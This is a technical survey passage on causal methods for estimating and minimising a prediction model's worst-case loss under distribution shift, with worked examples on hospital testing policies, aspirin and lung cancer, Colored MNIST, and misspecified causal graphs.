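Checking such an estimate requires data from the shifted distribution, so Thams and colleagues built a setting where they could generate it. They simulated attributes such as baldness, lipstick and glasses from a known causal graph, and used an image generator to produce faces with those attributes. A classifier then predicted gender from the image alone. They used the uncertainty set from the previous section, with 31 shift parameters and a limit of 2 on the length of δ. In each of 100 runs, they looked for the worst shift using 1,000 images from the training distribution, then generated new images under that shift to measure the classifier's actual accuracy.

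The classifier labelled 91.2% of the original images correctly. Shifts found with the quadratic approximation lowered its accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 points for shifts found by maximising the reweighted loss. The quadratic search found the more damaging shift in 96% of runs and took 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14. One typical shift from the quadratic search also did more damage than any of 400 random shifts of the same length.

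| Limit on δ | Search method | True accuracy under the shift it found | Accuracy the same method predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Quadratic | 87.4% | 86.3% |
| 2 | Reweighting | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 10 | Quadratic | 64.8% | 46.6% |
| 10 | Reweighting | 59.6% | 13.0% |

The reweighting search predicted far too large a drop in accuracy, even for small shifts. Thams and colleagues suggest that it overfits, because a search for the highest value of a noisy estimate tends to end up where the noise is large. The quadratic prediction is also quite inaccurate at the larger limit. The most reliable procedure was to use the quadratic approximation to find the shift, then use reweighting to estimate the accuracy under that one shift. At a limit of 10, this gave 62.5%, close to the true 64.8%.

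But the reweighting search found worse shifts at that limit, so the quadratic search had missed the worst case. Neither method gives an upper bound on the loss. Each shows only that the model can do at least this badly somewhere in the set. The test was also favourable, since the graph was correct and every mutable variable was recorded.

Developers can use the same calculation to choose between models. Thams and colleagues compared two models that predict disease. The age-only model has the same loss under every testing policy, while the full model also uses whether a test was ordered and its result. When the log-odds of testing could shift by the same amount for every patient, up to 1.5, the full model had the lower worst-case loss. The age-only model was better only if testing became much less common.

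### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Subbaswamy and colleagues do without a formula for the shift. As in their search for the worst 60% of patients, the developer chooses a proportion s and looks for the cases on which the model does worst. The selection may depend only on the mutable variables W and the variables Z whose distribution should stay fixed, and it must take the same proportion of cases at every value of Z:

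maximise (1/s) · E[ h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z) ] subject to E[ h(W, Z) | Z ] = s

Here h is the fraction of cases with given values of W and Z that enter the subpopulation, and μ is their expected loss. In effect, the distribution of W given Z can change in any way that makes no value more than 1/s times as common as before.

The solution is to rank the cases at each value of Z by expected loss and keep the top fraction s. If η(Z) is the cut-off, the worst-case loss is

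E[ η(Z) + max(μ(W, Z) − η(Z), 0) / s ]

The developer has to estimate μ and η, and errors in these estimates can bias the result when they come from flexible machine-learning methods. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore fit μ and η on one part of the data, apply them to another, and add a correction for the difference between actual and predicted losses in the selected cases. They prove that, if the fitted functions converge fast enough, the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and the usual confidence intervals are valid. The variance grows roughly as 1/s², so small subpopulations need a lot of data.

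They tried this on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records of emergency patients at one hospital. Doctors there ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients, while doctors at a second hospital in the same network, with a similar patient population, ordered it for 23%. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation also had a testing rate of 23% when s was 0.39. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which was well inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

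This is encouraging, but it is one comparison, and it used the second hospital's testing rate to choose s. A developer preparing for an unknown hospital wouldn't have that rate. The smaller the worst subpopulations were, the weaker the correlation between having sepsis and getting the test, so the model is most at risk of performing poorly in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. It still beat qSOFA, a simple and commonly used warning score, on all of its own worst subpopulations.

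Choosing s in advance is harder than it looks. Subpopulations below 27% lead to the hospital that tests only healthy people, as the previous section noted, but larger ones can be unrealistic too. For the rule "sick if and only if tested", the error is 0.27/s until it reaches 1, and each value of s corresponds to a particular testing policy:

| Size of subpopulation | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Error of the rule |
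|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 27% | 0.27 |
| 80% | 66% | 34% | 0.34 |
| 54% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 33% | 67% | 0.67 |
| 27% or less | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

The worst 40% of patients corresponds to a hospital where doctors test healthy patients twice as often as sick ones, though a developer who asks about it might think of it as a moderately large subgroup. Thams and colleagues show that the same happens with their trained model, which uses the test result as well as the order.

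They suggest showing domain experts the worst shift along with its loss, and tightening the limits if the shift is unrealistic. With no limits, their model's worst-case accuracy was 16%, in the hospital that tests only the healthy. They then let the general level of testing move freely but limited the extra change for sick patients to 1 on the log-odds scale. The worst-case accuracy rose to 50%, in a hospital that tests nobody. Finally, they assumed that all patients' log-odds move together and that the overall testing rate falls by at most 20 percentage points. This raised the worst-case accuracy to 69%, not far below the original 75%.

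Each calculation used the same model and data. Experts can use the procedure to rule out unrealistic hospitals, but a developer could also use it to keep adding limits until the worst-case loss looked acceptable. The testing rates behind each worst-case loss therefore matter as much as the loss itself.

### Guaranteed bounds for discrete models

A developer who knows more than the graph can compute a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* assumes that every variable is discrete and that the developer knows all the probabilities in the causal model. The prediction rule is added to the model as another variable, with the features as its parents. Software then translates the model into an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that computes the probability of any event, such as a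 false negative.

Each addition in the circuit sums over the possible values of a variable. To get the upper bound, the algorithm replaces the addition with a maximum wherever the variable is mutable, and sets that variable's own probabilities to 1. This lets an adversary pick the most harmful value each time. Computing the bound takes a single pass through the circuit, and the bound covers every change to the chosen mechanisms, including changes that give a variable new parents. The bound can be too high, because the adversary may pick different values for a variable in situations where its real parents have the same values. A lower bound comes from changing one conditional distribution at a time for as long as this makes false negatives more common.

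On three benchmark networks, the two bounds were never more than 1.6 percentage points apart, and they were equal for four of the eight sets of interventions. One of these sets contained about 10³⁶ interventions, far too many to check one by one.

The paper's main example is an insurer that predicts whether a claim's medical cost will be high, using the customer's age, driving history and model of car. The classifier misses a costly claim in 2.5% of all cases. If customers can alter their driving history, the bound on this rate is 7.2%, which means missing every costly claim, because the classifier always predicts a low cost for one value of driving history. If they can instead change the cushioning inside the car, which isn't an input to the classifier, the bound is 6.1%. In this case the misses increase because poor cushioning makes injuries more expensive, not because customers deceive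 the classifier. If they can change their driving history, car model and cushioning, the bound is 13.9%.

These guarantees depend on the accuracy of the probabilities in the model, which an insurer would have to estimate from data. The bounds do not account for errors in those estimates.

### Ranges for the structural equations

Avery and colleagues do allow for such errors, but when the developer is judging a policy instead of a prediction. In a contextual bandit, a decision-maker sees a person's features, chooses one of several actions and observes the outcome of that action only. The developer wants to know the lowest average outcome a policy could produce.

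Avery and colleagues write each mutable variable as a linear function of its parents plus noise. Besides the coefficient ranges from the previous section, they set ranges for the mean and standard deviation of the noise. They then find the worst case by minimising the expected outcome while keeping every quantity within its range. An effect that passes through several variables involves a product of unknown coefficients. Standard solvers handle such products badly, so Avery and colleagues replace each product with a new variable that has its own bounds. For binary variables, they approximate the logistic curve with three straight segments.

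If independence tests detect no difference in a mechanism between sources, that mechanism stays fixed. This keeps the uncertainty set small, but a test on little data can easily miss a real shift, and the estimated worst-case loss will then be too low.

Avery and colleagues compared their estimates with those from two methods based on Kullback–Leibler balls, using simulated data and data from an experiment on ways of encouraging people in Michigan to vote. In the voting data, they knew the outcomes in five cities and only the features in five more. Their method had the smallest bias in both comparisons. For the voting data, the "true" worst case was the worst outcome among the other cities on record, so the comparison covers differences between known cities, not a shift to a city unlike any of them. Their estimates varied more as they gave the wrong parents to more variables.

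### When a hidden common cause leaves the answer open

All these calculations require data on the parents of every mutable variable, or at least on enough variables to adjust for any missing parents. The aspirin example in the previous section doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody recorded smoking. Data from several hospitals can help, but may still not determine the model's loss in a new hospital.

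Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, study this case. The developer has data from several source environments and none from the target, and a selection diagram shows which mechanisms may differ between each source and the target. Many structural causal models may fit all of this and still disagree about the target. More cases from the same sources won't settle the matter. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore look for the highest loss that any of these models allows:

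maximise the model's risk in the target, over all collections of structural causal models that

- reproduce the data from every source, and
- share every mechanism that the selection diagram does not mark as different.

Computing a model's worst-case loss over the set is called partial transportability. For discrete variables, a canonical model makes the problem finite, even though a hidden variable could be anything.

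Suppose X and Y are binary, X affects Y, and the two have a hidden common cause. However complicated the hidden cause is, in any given case it can only set the value of X and determine how Y responds to X. There are two possible values of X and four possible responses (Y is always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X). Every case therefore belongs to one of eight types, and only the proportions of these types matter. The requirements to match the data and to share mechanisms both become linear equations in these proportions. The risk is also linear in them, so the worst case is the solution of a linear program.

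One example has two sources and a classifier that predicts Y to be the opposite of X. The classifier is wrong in roughly a tenth of cases in the first source and a twentieth in the second. The target shares the mechanism of Y with the first source and the mechanism of X with the second. The first source's data also fit a model in which X has no effect on Y and the hidden cause produces the entire association. In that model, Y is 1 in 23% of cases. In the second source, X is 1 in 14% of cases. The target could then have X and Y both equal to 0 in 77% of cases and both equal to 1 in 14%, so the classifier would be wrong 91% of the time.

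### Searching with neural networks

The number of types grows very quickly with the number of parents. A binary variable with five binary parents has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, types. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues replace the types with neural causal models, in which a small neural network generates each variable from its parents and random noise. Variables with a hidden common cause share some of this noise, and environments that share a mechanism use the same network for it. Training fits the networks to the source data while making the classifier's loss in the target as high as possible.

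Their algorithm, Neural-TR, first splits the graph into groups of variables connected by hidden common causes. If all the mechanisms in a group match those of some source, it learns that group directly from the source's data, so it only has to search over the remaining groups.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the solution is the exact worst case when data are unlimited. The proof assumes that the search reaches the maximum, but training by small gradient steps may stop short of it. For the classifier that predicts the opposite of X, they report a worst-case error of 0.18, far below the 0.91 that the constraints allow. Underestimating the worst case is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes a model look safer than it is.

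### A symptom can beat the causes

Another example in the paper is about which features a robust classifier should use. Ten binary causes determine Y, except that a hidden variable flips the result in 20% of cases. A feature W records whether the flip happened. It is rarely wrong in the two sources but is no better than chance in the target. A second feature, Z, is an effect of Y that copies Y in 90% of cases and W in the rest. The mechanisms of the ten causes and of W may change, while those of Y and Z stay fixed.

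| Features the classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first classifier looks nearly perfect until W stops being reliable. The second uses only the direct causes of Y, as proponents of the causal approach to robustness often recommend. Its error is the same in every environment, but it can't correct for the hidden flips. The third uses a consequence of Y and has a much lower error than the second in all three environments.

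Error on one target is weak evidence about the worst case, but here the worst case is easy to work out. The third classifier can only be wrong when Z copies W, so its error can't exceed 10% however W changes, which is half the error of the classifier that uses the causes. The first classifier would be wrong every time if W always recorded the opposite of what happened. Neural-TR again gave lower figures, about 5% for the third classifier and 90% for the first, but it ranked the three correctly.

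This is consistent with Meinshausen's result that the causal function is the best predictor under arbitrary interventions, because that result lets every variable except the outcome change, and here the mechanism of Z stays fixed. The same pattern appears in a simulated Alzheimer's example, where the mechanism for blood pressure may differ at the target hospital. In the worst case, models that used blood pressure did no better than chance, while a model that used only a symptom of the disease did better.

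### From finding the worst case to training against it

Since Neural-TR produces a distribution on which a given classifier does badly, it can also supply training data. Causal Robust Optimization, the training loop that Jalaldoust and colleagues build on it, works as follows:

1. Start with any classifier.
2. Use Neural-TR to find the target distribution on which it does worst, and draw a sample from that distribution.
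3. Add the sample to a collection, and retrain the classifier to minimise its highest loss on any sample in the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the new worst case is hardly worse than the losses already in the collection.

In the example with ten causes, the loop arrived at the classifier that uses only Z. Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested it on Colored MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in red or green, where the task is to predict whether a digit is at least five. Red goes with the label 1 in 90% of cases in one source and 80% in the other, and the selection diagram marks the mechanism for colour as mutable. They trained an image generator for each combination of label and colour. Because there is no hidden common cause, the only remaining unknowns were the shares of red images for the two labels, which correspond to the two testing rates in the laboratory example.

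A classifier trained in the ordinary way had a worst-case error of about 0.95. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest loss over the source environments, reached 0.90. Invariant risk minimisation, which searches for a relationship that holds in every source, reached 0.65. All three are worse than guessing, which has an error of 0.50, because they rely on colour and the worst target reverses the link between colour and label. Causal Robust Optimization reached about 0.25 in its third round, after it had received one sample in which green went with label 1 and another in which red did.

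Jalaldoust and colleagues note that the comparison is unfair, because the other three methods had no access to the selection diagram. They were trained on two sources in which colour predicted the label well, with no information that this would change. A developer who knows that it will change has a much simpler option in this case, which is to train a classifier on greyscale versions of the same images. That classifier also had a worst-case error of 0.25.

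## Training a predictor for the set

Causal Robust Optimization, the training loop described above, finds a robust classifier by generating one bad environment after another. When the mutable mechanisms may change without limit, the developer can often take the more direct approach of training a stable predictor, which is a model of a relationship that stays the same however those mechanisms change. The developer uses the graph to find this relationship, then fits the model to the training data.

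### Predicting from the direct causes

The best-known stable relationship is the one between a target and its direct causes. According to *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), the advantage of causal predictors is that their influence on the target stays the same when the environment changes. If Y = g(parents) + ε and the noise ε is independent of the parents, a model that predicts g(parents) has an expected squared error of Var(ε) in every environment. If outcomes instead vary more among old patients than among young ones, the noise depends on age, and the causal model's average error rises in a hospital with older patients even though the model stays correct at each age.

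A predictor's risk can be constant across U and still be high. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves that predicting the average of Y given a set of features X_S is minimax optimal, meaning that no model has a lower worst-case risk, when U contains every distribution with the same P(Y | X_S) as in training. For any distribution Q in U, there is another in U that has the same joint distribution of X_S and Y, but in which all other features are uninformative about Y once X_S is known. No model can beat the average of Y given X_S under this second distribution, and that average has the same error there as under Q. Every other model's worst-case risk is therefore at least as high.

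The direct causes can serve as X_S under two conditions. Y's own mechanism must not change, and no unrecorded variable may affect both Y and its causes. To see why hidden common causes matter, suppose that salt intake X raises blood pressure Y, and that stress H, which nobody records, affects both:

X = bH + N

Y = X + H

H and N are independent and have variance 1. In a country where b = 1, regressing blood pressure on salt gives a coefficient of 1.5 and a mean squared error of 0.5. The coefficient is above the causal value of 1 because a salty diet also indicates stress. In a country where stressed people eat less salt, with b = −1, the same model has an error of 2.5. The causal coefficient gives an error of 1 in both countries, but regressing blood pressure on salt doesn't find it. Estimating it takes further information, such as an instrument, which is a recorded variable that affects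 salt intake and has no other connection with blood pressure. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) develops a method of this kind for nonlinear models.

The optimality result also depends on the size of the set. If the developer knows that a symptom's mechanism is fixed, the set shrinks, and a model that uses the symptom may do better than one that uses only the causes, as in the earlier example with ten causes.

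### Choosing a stable subset of features

A developer with a selection diagram can look for the best stable subset of features as follows:

1. Take a subset of the features and check whether it blocks every path between the target and the selection nodes.
2. If it does, the distribution of the target given these features is the same in every environment, so fit an ordinary model that uses only them.
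3. Repeat this for every subset, and keep the stable model with the lowest loss on held-out training data.

Suppose a disease has two symptoms, and only the second has a mutable mechanism. If neither symptom affects the other, the first symptom and the causes of the disease form a stable subset. The second symptom is a collider between the disease and the selection node, so adding it would make the model unstable.

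Rojas-Carulla and colleagues fit a regression for each subset of predictors and test whether its residuals have the same distribution in all training environments, which doesn't require a causal diagram. They stress that no test on training data can show that the relationship will also hold in a new environment.

Subbaswamy and colleagues call the selection of a stable subset graph pruning, and their lung cancer example shows how it can fail. To recall the graph, smoking K affects both cancer T and aspirin use A, cancer and aspirin both affect chest pain C, and the selection node S points at aspirin. Nobody recorded smoking. The features are aspirin and chest pain, which leaves three non-empty subsets to check:

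- **Aspirin alone:** using A opens the path T ← K → A ← S, as noted earlier.
- **Chest pain alone:** C is a descendant of A, so using it opens the same path.
- **Both:** the subset contains A, so the path is open again.

Only the empty subset is stable, and a model with no features gives every patient the same probability of cancer. The laboratory example has the same problem, because the test order is a collider between the disease and the selection node, and the test result is a descendant of the order.

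### The surgery estimator

Pruning discards chest pain entirely, although the way cancer causes pain is the same in every hospital. The surgery estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues keeps this information by predicting from an interventional distribution. The developer imagines that someone set each patient's aspirin use to the value in the records, an intervention written do(A). On the graph, this removes both arrows into A, the one from smoking and the one from the selection node. Nobody has to carry out the intervention, because the remaining mechanisms determine its result:

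P(T, C | do(A)) = Σ_K P(K) · P(T | K) · P(C | T, A) = P(T) · P(C | T, A)

The factor P(A | K), the only one that differs between hospitals, has gone. Summing P(K) · P(T | K) over smokers and non-smokers gives P(T), the overall prevalence of cancer, so it no longer matters that nobody recorded smoking. Dividing by the total over all values of T turns this into a prediction:

P(T | C, do(A)) = P(T) · P(C | T, A) / Σ_t P(t) · P(C | t, A)

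Suppose half of all patients smoke, and 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have lung cancer. Among patients who take aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 5% of those without it have chest pain. In the training hospital, doctors give aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. A patient there who takes aspirin and has chest pain has a 58% probability of cancer. In a hospital with these two rates reversed, the probability is 30%. The surgery estimator gives 47% in both, which is correct for a hospital that prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking. The estimator uses aspirin's effect on pain but not its correlation with smoking.

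The general procedure is:

1. Replace each unrecorded variable with double-headed arrows between the recorded variables that it affects.
2. List the mutable variables, M.
3. For each subset Z of the other features, run the ID algorithm, an existing method that either expresses P(T | Z, do(M)) in terms of the training distribution or reports that this is impossible.
4. Fit a model for each expression, and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out training data.

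The procedure can help even when the target's own mechanism changes, for instance because smoking causes more cancer in some places than in others. No subset of features is stable in this case, not even the empty one. The procedure then drops P(T) as well and predicts from P(C | T, A) alone, which amounts to assuming in advance that every value of T is equally likely.

### When the estimator exists

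An interventional distribution is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables determine it uniquely. With one mutable variable, the interventional distribution is identifiable if no chain of double-headed arrows connects that variable to anything it directly affects. The aspirin example meets this condition because the only double-headed arrow joins aspirin to cancer, and aspirin directly affects only chest pain.

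Doctors prescribe aspirin because of heart disease, which can also cause chest pain. If the graph had only one more arrow, from heart disease to aspirin, and nobody recorded heart disease, aspirin and chest pain would have a hidden common cause. The training data could then no longer separate aspirin's effect on pain from that of heart disease, and the procedure would fall back on the prevalence P(T).

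Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound (every predictor it returns is stable) and complete (if it fails, no stable surgery estimator exists). They also show that it succeeds whenever pruning does, and in some cases where pruning doesn't. In *Finding Invariant Predictors Efficiently via Causal Structure*, Lee, Rahman and Kocaoglu (2023) point out that the published algorithm doesn't explicitly try interventions on additional, non-mutable features, although the proofs assume that it does.

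In a simulation of the aspirin example with linear equations and normal noise, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared three methods in 50,000 test environments. Ordinary regression did best near the training environments, but its error grew quickly in environments further from them. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' method should have chosen the empty subset, but in 70% of runs it accepted all the features and so behaved like ordinary regression. Only the surgery estimator was consistently stable. The test was severe, since the effect of smoking on aspirin use ranged from −100 to 100, although its training values were mostly between −2 and 2. The surgery estimator also had the correct graph, which the other methods didn't use.

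### When the estimator is minimax optimal

Stability doesn't guarantee the lowest worst-case risk. Subbaswamy and colleagues give two sufficient conditions under squared loss, both for the estimator that uses all the non-mutable features:

- The interventional distribution equals an ordinary conditional distribution, P(T | W), for some features W.
- The interventional distribution is identifiable and doesn't depend on the values of the mutable features.

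Under the first condition, the estimator reduces to a stable subset, and the proof follows the one by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. The aspirin estimator meets neither condition, since its predictions depend on aspirin use.

A graph known as the front-door graph meets the second. Suppose a prescription M determines the level of a drug in the blood, Z, which affects recovery, T. Unrecorded frailty affects both the prescription and recovery, and prescribing habits are mutable. No subset of features is stable, not even the empty one, but the surgery estimator exists:

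P(T | Z, do(M)) = Σ_m P(T | m, Z) · P(m)

The result depends only on the blood level. But the optimality claim seems to require a further assumption, such as additive noise. For example, suppose 10% of patients are frail, and the blood level almost always follows the prescription. At a low level, the recovery score is 1 for frail patients and 0 for the rest. At a high level, it is 0.3 or −0.3 at random. The estimator predicts 0.1 at a low level and 0 at a high one. In a hospital that gives the drug to everyone except the frail, its mean squared error is 0.16. A model that predicts 0.3 instead of 0.1 at a low level has a mean squared error of at most about 0.13 in any hospital.

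Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, found that a stable predictor can fail to have the lowest worst-case error even without hidden variables. Their counterexample has the same graph as the laboratory test example. Suppose 10% of patients are sick, and the test is positive for 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The surgery estimator gives a probability of disease of 50% after a positive test, about 1% after a negative one, and 10% without a test. In a hospital that tests all the healthy patients and none of the sick, its mean squared error is 0.104. Predicting 10% for every patient gives an error of 0.090 in any hospital. The estimator does worse here because testing makes its predictions less accurate on average for healthy patients and more accurate for sick ones, and this hospital tests only the healthy.

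Liu and colleagues also prove a condition under which using all the stable features is optimal, provided there are no hidden common causes and the target's own mechanism is fixed. The condition is that the target has no direct arrow to any variable downstream of the mutable variables it directly affects. It fails in the laboratory graph, because the disease directly affects the test result, which is downstream of the test order.

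When the condition fails, they estimate the worst-case risk for each stable subset and choose the subset with the lowest. They prove that the worst case occurs when each mutable variable is a fixed function of its parents, like a rule of testing only healthy people, so they train a neural network to find the most harmful function. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead choose the subset with the lowest loss on held-out training data, which measures accuracy under the old mechanisms. In a simulation where the condition failed, this ranking was roughly the reverse of the ranking by worst-case error. However, choosing correctly only slightly reduced the highest error over the test environments, from 1.10 to 1.08.

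### Faster searches

With d candidate features there are 2^d subsets, so these searches quickly become impractical as d grows. Liu and colleagues save time by grouping subsets that must have the same worst-case risk. If two subsets share some features, and those features make the rest of both subsets irrelevant to the target, only one needs checking. In a data set on Alzheimer's disease, this reduced about 33.6 million subsets to 25,307 groups, and the estimated running time from 6.4 years to 42 hours. The saving depends on the graph and is largest when most variables have at most two neighbours.

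Lee and colleagues use the graph to avoid most of the calls to the ID algorithm. They first find the largest group of variables that contains the target, is linked together by hidden common causes, and in which every member affects the target through other members. If a selection node points at any variable in this group, no surgery estimator exists and the search can stop. In the salt example, salt affects blood pressure and shares a hidden cause with it, so the two form such a group, and a selection node on salt intake rules out an estimator. (Lee and colleagues' definition also excludes the cases where the target's own mechanism changes.)

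Otherwise, intervening on the variables with arrows into the group gives a stable predictor. The ID4IP algorithm repeats this for groups that include the target's effects and the variables that share hidden causes with it, and then adds features greedily. The number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the graph. If any surgery estimator exists, ID4IP finds at least one, but not necessarily the best.

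Lee and colleagues tested this on ALARM, a patient-monitoring network with 37 variables, some of which they hid. Within two minutes, ID4IP found a predictor with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.83, while the exhaustive search reached 0.57. On a network of 11 proteins, where the exhaustive search is manageable, both methods scored 0.80.

### Three levels of stable distribution

Pruning and surgery both work by cutting the target off from unstable arrows, but they differ in how much else they remove. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, arrange stable distributions in three levels according to this precision:

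| Level | Form | What it can remove | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(Y \| Z) | Whole paths, including their stable arrows | Training data on Y and Z |
| Interventional | P(Y \| Z, do(W)) | All arrows into W | An identifiable distribution |
| Counterfactual | P(Y \| Z, W*) | A single arrow into W | Identifiability and the form of the structural equations |

Here W* is the value that W would have had if one of its causes had been different. Suppose a disease affects how many tests a patient gets, an unrecorded condition affects both the disease and the number of tests, and only the direct effect of the disease on testing varies between hospitals. Intervening on the number of tests removes the unstable arrow from disease to testing, but it also removes the stable association through the unrecorded condition. W*, the number of tests the patient would have had without the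 disease, keeps that association. But W* is hard to use in this case, because calculating it requires knowing whether the patient has the disease and how strongly the disease affects testing in the new hospital.

Every stable conditional distribution is also an interventional one, and every stable interventional distribution is also a counterfactual one. A developer who finds no stable subset of features may therefore still find a stable predictor among the interventional or counterfactual distributions.

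In a linear model, subtraction removes an arrow between two features. If each unit of X raises Z by λ units, then Z − λX is Z without that effect.

### What stability costs

Subbaswamy and colleagues use a linear model of this kind to compare stable and ordinary predictors. The target Y affects a feature X with an unstable coefficient λ, and X affects a second feature, Z. A version with simple numbers is:

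X = λY + N_X

Z = X + Y + N_Z

Y and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1, and λ is 5 in training. Subtracting X from Z gives Z* = Y + N_Z, which doesn't involve λ. The stable predictor is Z*/2, and its mean squared error is 0.5 in every environment. An ordinary regression on X and Z gives (5X + Z*)/27. In an environment with coefficient λ, its error is

((26 − 5λ)² + 26) / 729

In training this is only 0.04, because X is almost a copy of 5Y. The ordinary model is better than the stable one when λ is between about 1.5 and 8.9, and worse outside that range.

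A developer who is sure that λ will stay between 2 and 8 can do better than either. Among linear models, X/7 + 2Z*/7 has the lowest worst-case error over that range, 0.29. This illustrates Christiansen and colleagues' point that causal models need not be optimal when interventions are bounded.

| λ in the new environment | Ordinary model | Stable model | Model for λ from 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
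| −5 | 3.60 | 0.50 | 2.14 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 5 (training) | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Compared with a model refitted to each environment, the stable model loses the most accuracy where the unstable relationship is strongest. The refitted model would have an error of 1/(λ² + 2), which equals the stable model's 0.5 when λ is 0 and approaches zero as λ grows. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for linear models with normal variables in general.

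Their proof that a stable predictor has constant error also covers only such models, and only when the variables have means of zero. In the original laboratory example, where half the patients are sick, the surgery estimator gives untested patients a 50% probability of disease and bases its prediction for tested patients on the result alone. Its mean squared error is 0.25 in a hospital that tests nobody and 0.20 in one that tests everybody. In the training hospital, its error is 0.22 and the ordinary model's is 0.18. Both models have an error of 0.24 in the hospital that cut testing to 33% of the sick and 6% of the healthy, so even a fairly large shift gives no reason to prefer the stable model. In the hospital that tests only healthy patients, the ordinary model's error rises to 0.47, while the surgery estimator's stays at 0.22.

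The choice therefore depends on which environments the developer expects. In a simulation, Subbaswamy and colleagues drew λ from a normal distribution centred on its training value. The ordinary model had the lower average error when the standard deviation was below about 3.1, and the stable model did above that. The ordinary model's worst error was higher at every standard deviation they tested. They also tested a compromise, which starts from the stable model and adds unstable features as long as they reduce the average error. When the standard deviation was below about 3.3, its worst error was as high as the ordinary model's, because a rule based on averages gives little weight to rare, extreme environments. On bicycle-rental data, the unstable model also had a lower average error and a higher maximum error than the stable one.

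Rojas-Carulla and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a target with one unstable effect. If the effect's coefficient varies around zero, ordinary regression on the pooled training data does no better on average in new environments than a model that ignores the effect. If the coefficient varies around some other value, they can guarantee this only when the variation is large enough.

An ordinary model is reasonable when new environments will resemble the old ones and the developer can notice a change and retrain before the errors do much harm. A stable predictor makes more sense when the model will be used in unfamiliar environments, when an unstable relationship might disappear or reverse, or when failure in a single environment would do serious harm. A model trained for a limited range of environments can have a lower worst-case error than either, but only if the environments it meets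 stay within that range. At λ = −5, the model trained for λ between 2 and 8 has more than four times the error of the stable one.

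## How a wrong graph changes the guarantee

Every worst-case loss so far depends on the causal graph being correct. Training data alone often can't confirm that it is, because two graphs can fit the data equally well but lead to different uncertainty sets.

### The direction of one arrow

Suppose X and Y can each be 0 or 1, the two values of Y are equally common, and X equals Y 80% of the time for each value of Y. The mechanism of X may change in any way, while the mechanism of Y stays fixed. The rule that predicts Y = X has an error of 0.2 in training.

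If X causes Y, the uncertainty set is { Q(X) · P(Y | X) }. A new environment may have more or fewer cases with X = 1, but Y still equals X in 80% of cases, whether X is 0 or 1. The rule's error is therefore 0.2 in every permitted environment.

If Y causes X, the set is { P(Y) · Q(X | Y) }. It contains an environment where X is always the opposite of Y, so the rule's worst-case error is 1. No other rule can guarantee an error below 0.5, because the set also contains an environment where X is always 0. In that environment, X gives no information about Y, so any rule gets half the cases wrong on average.

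In training, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 0.4, and the other two pairs each have probability 0.1. Both graphs can produce this distribution, so more data from the same environment won't show whether the worst-case error is 0.2 or 1. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, point out that two variables alone offer no conditional independence to test, so the two graphs are Markov equivalent. They contrast predicting an effect from its cause with "anticausal" prediction of a cause from its effect. Recognising a handwritten 7 is anticausal, for example, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image.

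Assuming that Y causes X is also risky. A developer who assumes this might predict Y = 1 for every case and expect an error of 0.5 everywhere. But if X actually causes Y, then when X is always 0, Y = 1 in only 20% of cases and the error is 0.8. Only a coin flip guarantees an error of 0.5 under both graphs, so guarding against both does no better than random guessing in this example.

### A hidden common cause

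Now suppose that neither variable causes the other, and that in training both copy H, a fair coin flip that nobody records. Since X equals Y throughout training, a developer who assumes X → Y expects the rule Y = X to have an error of 0 however X changes. But if a new environment sets X to 1 − H, the rule is wrong every time, even though Y still equals H.

Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Independence*, study this problem in the search for faulty components in systems such as cloud services. With a hidden common cause, a fault in X can change P(Y | X) and so make Y look faulty too. For binary variables, they use an inequality that holds for all x and y if only the mechanism of X has changed:

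P_old(X = x, Y = y) + P_new(X = x, Y = 1 − y) ≤ 1

In the coin example, the change to X = 1 − H gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the largest sum the inequality allows. An environment where X is always 1 and Y is always 0 gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which exceeds that limit, so the mechanism of Y must have changed as well. A graph with a hidden common cause therefore still rules out some environments.

A developer who omits a hidden variable from the graph can't mark its distribution as mutable. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) compares three graphs in which an unrecorded variable U varies between environments. If U affects only the cause, the result is covariate shift or label shift. If U affects both X and Y, both P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can change. In one simulation where U affected both, Y rose with X within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative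 slope. Invariant risk minimisation and group distributionally robust optimisation gave similar results to the pooled regression.

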